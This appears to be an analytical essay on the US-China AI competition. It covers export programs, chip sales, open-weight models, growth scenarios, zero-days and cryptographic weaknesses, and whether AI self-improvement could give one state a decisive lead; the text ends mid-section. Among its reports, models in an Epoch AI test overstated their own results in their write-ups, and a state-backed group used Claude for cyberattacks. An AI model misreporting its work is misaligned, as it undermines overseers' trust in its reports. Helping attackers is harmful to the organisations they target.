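The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for taking part. Companies form a consortium and assemble a package with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American officials offer it to foreign buyers, who can take all or some of the layers. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans should normally own most of the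 company behind the model. The department can make exceptions for a "national champion" in the buyer's own country, but it excludes Chinese open-weight models. Reviewers also consider whether the security measures fit American standards such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A ministry that buys a package could therefore follow NIST's guidance without any vote in an international committee.

In return, a consortium may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export license applications, and referrals to federal lenders, though the department guarantees none of these.

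The order calls for complete packages in response to Chinese competition. *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the order by the think tank IAPS, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios explained that governments in poorer countries often struggle to sort through what American companies offer, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages. A complete package may also discourage buyers from running Chinese models on American chips. But IAPS points out that if American companies supply everything, including the applications, local companies have little left to build.

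The program was slow to start. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion before the Commerce Department opened applications in April 2026. The department had received 78 by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel of the department said that was three times what officials had expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the department approved the first 33 consortia in mid-November, including one led by the business software company Salesforce. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

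So 16 months after the order, the main result was a catalog. Approval doesn't guarantee a sale, and there is little public evidence that the program has yet won a customer who would otherwise have bought Chinese technology. Its funds are also limited. The two main federal lenders together had about $112 billion in unused capacity when IAPS looked at them. Even if they spent all of it on AI, which they won't, it would be about a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. IFP, another think tank, believes the government has neither the money nor the diplomats to support AI exports everywhere.

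A harder problem for the American AI exports program is finding deals that need its help. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), a critique of the program's design, reports that the first project officials promoted was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. That deal might well have happened without the program. The countries that could realistically buy from China instead are also the most anxious to avoid depending on either power, so an official American package may put them off.

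France moved its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical records, from Microsoft's cloud to a French supplier after years of argument over whether the American government could get at the data. It was able to reverse its choice of vendor, though slowly and for only one system. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues instead that choosing an AI vendor also means choosing its country's rules on privacy and security, and that the choice becomes "nearly impossible to reverse".

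### The 5G comparison

Technology companies have been among the strongest supporters of the adoption argument. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Commerce Committee that the race with China would depend above all on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". He argued that the first to achieve wide adoption would be hard to displace, citing Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, in 5G mobile networks. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, warned at the same hearing that customers who couldn't get American chips would use others. Both had a commercial interest in this view. Microsoft sells cloud services around the world and had campaigned that year against limits on chip exports to many friendly countries.

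Just Security also warns of a repeat of 5G, but the example only partly supports hurrying. 5G is a formal standard that companies from many countries wrote together through 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies. Huawei makes equipment to that standard, as do its European rivals Ericsson and Nokia, and the American company Qualcomm earns patent fees from it. South Korean and American operators launched the first commercial 5G phone services in April 2019, but manufacturers from neither country came to lead the market for network equipment. Huawei's strength came from low prices, Chinese state-backed loans and the 4G networks it had already built. Early 5G equipment had to work closely with an operator's 4G equipment, so operators often found it easiest to stay with the same supplier.

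Removing Huawei's equipment proved expensive but possible. In 2020 the British government ordered operators to take it out of their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this and earlier restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. American regulators put the cost of replacing Chinese equipment in mostly small, rural networks at about $5 billion. A poorer country might not be able to afford such costs. But replacing an AI model mostly involves software and testing. Network equipment is more like data centers and the chips inside them, which owners expect to use for years.

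### Should American companies sell chips to China?

Nvidia and Anthropic both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about what matters more: how many of the world's developers use American technology, or how much more compute American developers have than Chinese ones.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has often pointed out that a large share of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Huawei's. Huawei would then have revenue to improve its chips and a growing stock of software to run on them, and could sell both abroad. This is Arthur's model with Chinese programmers as the early adopters. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, also judged success by global market share. He defended selling less advanced chips to China so that Huawei wouldn't have its home market to itself. The restrictions reduced Nvidia's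 sales in China. In October 2025, Huang said that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero.

Anthropic replies that compute is what Chinese developers need most, and that selling it to them gives up the American lead. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than nearly all humans would take millions of chips. China's access to those chips might therefore determine whether it had such systems at about the same time as the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chips can also help train a dangerous model soon after they arrive, whereas any dependence on American software takes years to benefit the United States.

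Both companies would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia would sell more chips, and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have fewer.

Huang's argument depends on Chinese buyers staying with Nvidia when they have a choice, and Beijing doesn't want them to. In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to avoid some of the chips Nvidia had designed for China. That December, Sacks said China was rejecting a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If Chinese companies will leave as soon as domestic chips are good enough, American sales mostly help them through the shortage. Continued use of CUDA might still slow the growth of Huawei's software, but the lock-in looks weak.

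The case for selling chips is much stronger in countries that have no chip industry to protect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly strict export controls on these countries would shut American companies out of major markets and probably slow AI development.

The United States has both restricted and allowed AI chip exports to China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Officials then approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by the end of May 2026, but the records in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

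In November 2026 the government tightened its rules against evading the chip export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and some other countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, although American-owned companies there are exempt if they report what they are doing. Just Security lists Southeast Asia and Latin America among the regions where China is pushing hardest to sell its own AI. The Commerce Department is therefore slowing sales in some of the markets where its export program is supposed to speed them up. The same month, it agreed to allow tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips into Qatar, according to the U.S. Department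 of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

Huang was more guarded before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but he did not explicitly argue for selling to China. He also wrote that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This concedes part of Anthropic's argument, since who gets chips first would hardly matter if market share alone decided the race.

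The setting may partly explain Huang's caution about asking for more sales. He admitted to the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted that door "slammed shut", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

### A standard that Anthropic gave away

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is one of the most successful standards in AI, although Anthropic was neither the first company to try to set one nor the largest. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as travel sites, but it dropped them the following year. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open specification for connecting any AI assistant to any data source or software tool.

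MCP reduces duplicated work. If five assistants each need a separate connection to each of 100 tools, programmers have to build 500 connections. If they all follow the same protocol, programmers need to write only 105 pieces of software, one for each assistant and tool. The protocol becomes more useful for assistants as more tools adopt it, and more useful to toolmakers as more assistants do, so it has the increasing returns of Arthur's model.

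OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google followed in April. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. By then, Anthropic reported, programmers were downloading the main MCP software kits more than 97 million times a month.

Anthropic gained some influence over how assistants work, and Claude could use all the tools that other people built, but so could ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI would probably have hesitated to rely on a protocol that a competitor could change at will or start charging for. The standard spread quickly in part because Anthropic gave up the control that would have made it a barrier to rivals.

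### Chinese open-weight models abroad

Chinese developers have won many foreign users without having the most capable models. Users abroad can adapt Chinese open-weight models to a local language and run them without sending data to the developer. The best of these models trails the American leaders by roughly three months, but a company with a simple task and a small budget may care more about those advantages than about the gap.

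American developers also had an early lead in open-weight models, and Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for such work in 2023, but that lead did not last. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI program released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier versions.

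Data on actual use support the same conclusion. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% of usage on OpenRouter in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13%. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 18% of the market in Ethiopia and 43% in Russia, where several American services are unavailable. None of these figures is a good measure of the whole market. Download counts include repeat downloads by automated systems, OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers who like to experiment, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek. But together the figures make it unlikely that foreign users simply choose the best model. An American developer worried about losing them might do better to release a cheaper or free model than to finish its next frontier model three months sooner.

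It's less clear what China gains from this popularity. Programmers around the world become familiar with Chinese models, and the models carry some of Beijing's censorship, although users can train much of it out. But Alibaba earns nothing directly when a startup in Brazil downloads Qwen, and it cannot take the model back or raise the price. Huawei has more power over a phone company that depends on it for repairs and spare parts. The Brazilian startup may also run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data center, in which case most of the money it spends on running the model goes to American companies. A buyer in the American export program could similarly take only the hardware from an approved package and run a Chinese model on it.

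## What would the leading country gain in growth and in intelligence?

Selling AI abroad brings in little money compared with the size of the whole economy. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, roughly a third of one percent of American output. For an AI lead to make the United States much richer, most of the gain has to come from Americans using the technology. A lead might also help the country spy on its rivals and stop them from spying on it.

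### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Rich economies have grown at fairly steady rates for decades, so their relative sizes have changed slowly. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research group that studies advanced AI, explains how AGI might end this pattern. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, an economy could in effect build workers too. More output would pay for more chips and robots, which would produce still more output, and the growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger.

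In the essay's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If output starts at Y₀, after t years it is Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where k is the growth rate per unit of output. Suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40, k is 0.0005, and the two don't trade or copy each other's technology. A initially grows at 3% a year and B at 2%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's growth rate | B's growth rate | A's share of the total |
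|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

Little seems to change for 20 years, and then A pulls far ahead of B. B isn't poor at the end, since its output has nearly tripled, but that output is very small compared with A's. If both countries had grown at a constant 3%, A's share would still be 60%. The formula gives A infinite output a few months after year 33, so in reality something would have to slow its growth. If the starting growth rates were ten times higher, the whole process would take a little over three years.

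In this model, the bigger economy wins, even if another country invented AGI. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world had the same technology and traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. Forethought thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's share above half before other countries catch up. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

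The essay gives the most weight to a different objection, that other countries would copy the leader. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. An American company might sell AI that tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Several American companies would compete for such deals. For the United States to outgrow everyone else, its government would have to block sales that made Americans richer. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely form of that effort is a group of allies extending today's chip export controls against authoritarian states.

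A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because no humans would know them. A head start of years, or perhaps months, might then be enough. This is a fair answer to the worry about spies, but a weaker one to the example of the German factory, whose staff learn from what it buys.

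Tasks that AI can't speed up may also limit growth. If AI eliminates 80 days of a 100-day project but can't shorten the other 20, the project goes only five times faster, however capable the AI is. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* considered this and other arguments against expecting growth of around 30% a year, the rate A reaches in year 30. It judged such growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

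Most economists expect far less. In April 2026, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. The estimates it collected of how much AI will raise output after ten years range from about 1% for the United States, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 45%. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide. The chapter mostly leaves out AGI, but it cites a calculation that the economy would grow 45% a year if AI could do every human task.

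On an estimate like Goldman's, arriving first brings some economic gain but not dominance. Suppose the 7% gain in output builds up evenly over ten years and a rival starts three years late. The rival's output is never more than about 2% below what it would have been without the delay, and it catches up by year 13. In total, the rival loses about a fifth of one year's output.

### Earlier industrial revolutions

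Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments have misread the history of how countries rise. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is about general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, eventually change most industries. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade policy think tank, Ding said the historical record led him to explain a country's rise by diffusion, the spread of a technology among the people who use it. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating the most exciting new industry.

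His cases cover three industrial revolutions. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding told ChinaTalk that Britain, though famous for cotton textiles, pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands through the slow spread of iron machinery and mechanization across its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook everyone by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that Washington feared Japan would become the leading economic power. It didn't, which Ding attributes to American businesses using computers more widely.

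Diffusion is slow because a new technology usually brings little gain until people reorganize their work around it. Paul David described how this happened with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Ding emphasizes training because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local uses.

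If Ding is right, the countries racing to AGI are mostly pursuing the wrong goal. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, reports that Ding believes leaders in both Washington and Beijing "learned the wrong lessons from previous industrial revolutions". Ding also told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. The United States could then come out ahead economically even if a Chinese laboratory reached AGI first, and training technicians might do more for growth than finishing a model three months sooner.

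Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI, unlike their technologies, can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can already rewrite a company's software, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory or teach the staff to use it. AGI might do much of the work of adoption. The leading country could also cut off foreign users of a model that runs in its data centers, which Britain could not do with a machine it had already sold. Still, hospitals would need regulators' approval and factories would need new equipment. Ding's history seems the better guide only as long as people have to fit AI into their work.

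### What the American figures show

The American economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). An annualized rate is the growth a full year at that pace would produce, so output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. Brown attributes the upward revision from the first estimate of 3.4% to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI build-out and software pushed up.

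This growth comes from building AI, not from AI making people more productive. A new data center adds to GDP even if it is never put to good use. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, used the first estimate and reported that investment in computers and related equipment had risen at a 37.4% rate. Data centers were also squeezing out home building, which fell, and chip imports held down growth because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. A country that built its data centers three years later would get a similar boost then. The 4.3% figure is good evidence that the race is keeping builders and suppliers busy, but it is weak evidence of what the winner would gain.

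Output per hour of work is a better measure of whether AI is helping. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that it rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. On December 8, the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised that to 2.4%. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth in the latest quarter was much stronger, at an annualized 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary too much for one to establish a new trend.

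Large gains could still come later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the White House economists note that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology bought in the 1970s and 1980s. But a long lag weakens the case for hurrying, because if businesses need ten years to benefit from a new model, a country loses little growth by receiving it three months late.

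### Finding software flaws first

A few months can matter much more in espionage. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders read or change information they shouldn't. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Whoever finds one can report it, which protects everybody who installs the repair, or keep it secret and use it to spy. The American government has an interagency process for deciding which to do with the flaws its agencies find.

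AI makes the search for software flaws faster and cheaper. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones, and that attackers already knew about the flaw and were about to use it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies instead of releasing it, so that they could repair their software before others had a model as good at finding flaws. The country where such a model is built can get that head start for its own agencies and businesses.

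Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 secret software flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND report. On average, a flaw and the method for exploiting it stayed useful for almost seven years, and outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. At that rate, half the stockpile would still be secret after nearly 12 years. AI probably shortens this time a lot, because several companies' models can now search the same code. If outsiders found 10% of the remaining flaws each month, half would be exposed in under seven months.

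A software fix doesn't end the danger until people install it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's method for exploiting the flaw. WannaCry, a malicious program that used that method, spread around the world 59 days after the fix came out and disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA knew about the flaw first, but computers in Britain and the United States were also exposed to it.

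Rivals can also use the leader's models, so they can benefit from the best model without building it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. Hosting the service in the United States still helped, because Anthropic could see what the group was doing, close its accounts and warn the targets. It could not have done that if the attackers had downloaded the model.

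### Weaknesses in encryption

Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on easy calculations that are very hard to reverse. RSA, a common system, depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very slow. A mathematical shortcut would be more useful to a spy than a flaw in one program, because thousands of products use the same few systems. A sufficiently large quantum computer would provide such a shortcut, so the American standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics.

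In late 2026 AI companies made two sets of discoveries about cryptography. On November 30 Anthropic published results that an unreleased Claude model had found about lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points behind two of NIST's new standards. The main result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice systems. A panel of experts concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the new standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far out of reach. The panel expects the attack to improve soon and recommends continuing the move to the new standards. On December 3 NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move.

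The other discoveries are more serious for systems in use today, and the public knows much less about them. On December 2 the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some current cryptography, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

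On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the week's conflicting warnings had rattled markets, and the companies and the government worked together to calm them.

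Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the findings from the NSA. The NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but that it was not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Because the leading developers are American, the United States knew before even one of its closest allies and could decide whom to tell, which is a real intelligence advantage. It is not publicly known whether American agencies can use the weaknesses to read anyone's messages. By urging everyone to replace the affected systems, the government has at least reduced what it could gain from exploiting the weaknesses.

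Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness. Organizations have to replace the method wherever they use it, including in old equipment, and this takes years.

| Who is switching | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, own systems | 2027 (previously 2029) |
| US high-value systems, exchange of keys | 2030 |
| US high-value systems, digital signatures | 2031 |
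| Highest priorities under British guidance | January 1, 2031 |
| US agencies, everything | 2035 |

The American government's dates come from a June 2026 executive order, which Matishak and Martin describe in *Feds* (2026). The Cloudflare and British dates are in Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026), a blogger's comparison of the announcements. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable, but the NCSC has kept its dates and advises most users to take a "measured approach".

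Switching also doesn't protect messages that a rival has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If one of them records an embassy's message in 2026 and learns to break the encryption in 2030, it can read a message that was supposed to stay secret until 2036. A country that finds a weakness first can start switching sooner and leave fewer vulnerable messages for others to collect.

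A monopoly on this kind of knowledge may not last long. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. In their statement, they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is one of the better arguments for hurrying, since a defender who learns of a weakness two years late can't go back and protect the messages sent in those two years. But it mainly supports testing existing models and replacing old encryption quickly. China would benefit from the new encryption standards too, and every developer's next model might find other weaknesses.

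### Data that passes through a country's platforms

A government that can order a company to hand over data doesn't need to break into the company's systems. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, has let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American providers without a separate warrant for each person. The CLOUD Act of 2018 makes clear that a valid American legal demand can cover data an American company stores abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Such fears lay behind the French health data dispute. China's 2017 intelligence law likewise requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and DeepSeek's app stores its users' data in China.

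AI assistants could make this kind of access more valuable. People type a few words into a search engine, but they may give an assistant a company's contracts or an official's draft speech, and an agent may have access to the whole inbox. AI also makes large collections of messages easier to use, since a model can translate and sort far more than an agency's staff could read.

Covert access to other governments' messages can last for decades. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments over the years. They rigged some of the machines so they could read the messages. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018, and the full story came out only in 2020. The governments chose Crypto AG because they trusted a Swiss supplier, so the operation depended on the company's reputation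 as much as on its technology.

Legal access is easier to see and therefore easier to avoid. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how American agencies collected data from technology companies, foreign customers began asking for local storage and for encryption that the provider couldn't unlock. The European Union's highest court struck down a major data-transfer agreement with the United States in 2020, partly because of American surveillance law. A ministry can also avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A government that uses its access too freely may drive away the customers who made the access valuable. It can also get this access through any model that many foreigners use, even if that model isn't the world's best.

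### The government as customer and gatekeeper

The government acts on its interest in all this partly by giving developers contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for companies of their size. The full amount would equal about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But government work can reassure other buyers about security, and it gives a company allies in Washington when it needs permits, electricity or export licenses.

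Competition can also hurt a developer that refuses a government demand. In February 2026 the Defense Department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. Anthropic sued the government, but its position was considerably weaker because the government could get a similar service elsewhere.

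The government has more power over AI developers through its ability to keep models off the market than through its contracts. In June 2026 it suspended sales of Anthropic's best models for about three weeks. GPT-6 Astra kept its advantage for 19 days that autumn, so a suspension of this length can outlast a commercial lead. Anthropic still grew, but any developer planning a release now has to consider that the government might delay it while competitors keep selling.

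Security concerns can therefore slow a developer down as well as speed it up. Officials want American models to find weaknesses before anyone else's do, but they also want a say in who uses those models and what their developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government on what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses and when, and they are keeping their methods secret. A company with less capable models would have had nothing to report, so it would not have taken part in those discussions.

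## Could a lead in AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

Some supporters of a fast American AI program fear that the first state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, militarily if necessary. Researchers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. It would be much greater than the advantage of knowing about a weakness in encryption before rivals do, which can help a country read their secrets but leaves their armies intact. If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, coming second could be a disaster even for a country whose AI was only a few months behind.

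The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. A small lead in AI therefore grows into a large one.
3. The leading state turns its better AI into superior weapons and military planning.
4. Its rivals can't catch up, steal the technology or attack in time to stop this.
5. So no state can accept second place.

The conclusion depends on all of the first four steps. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

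### Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), where its holder could be a government, a company or the AI itself. Bostrom thought that whether one project gained such a lead depended largely on how long AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had begun, but if it took decades, several could advance together. Gaps in past technology races had varied a lot. The United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

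Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead in AI could be a matter of national survival. He predicts that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He mainly compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

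Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a state a decisive military advantage. This is plausible if progress becomes ten times faster, because a two-year lead would then equal 20 years of progress at the old pace, though a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. Aschenbrenner also suggests that "mere months" could be enough, but that would require an even faster intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself from human level to far above it almost at once.

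In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supplies, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same deal than continuing to compete. In his 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei raised the possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI could help build smarter AI. The entente offers rivals more than Aschenbrenner's plan does, but it also requires a lead too large for them to resist.

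### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies use AI to build AI, but it is less clear how much faster this makes them. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The estimate is also weak evidence of how much faster the research went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast.

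The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Claude's judgment about research seems to be improving. In an internal experiment, Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The same article cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

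In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

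In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may be consistent with the October report, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to keep up a steady rate of improvement. But the report is better evidence, since Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement.

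The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method that people had recently developed, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which did not know of the method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, which made the test easier.

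Owen's full report calls this early evidence, and it covers only one invention. A frontier developer could also give its models far more computing time. Still, the tests and the companies' own figures suggest that AI now speeds up research considerably but does not yet run it. Amodei may be right that the process has begun, but nobody has shown that it will keep accelerating by itself.

### Would a small lead become a large one?

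A hypothetical example shows how a lead could grow. The leader's AI doubles in ability after 12 months, then after six more, then three, then one and a half, because each version speeds up work on the next. A rival follows the same path three months later.

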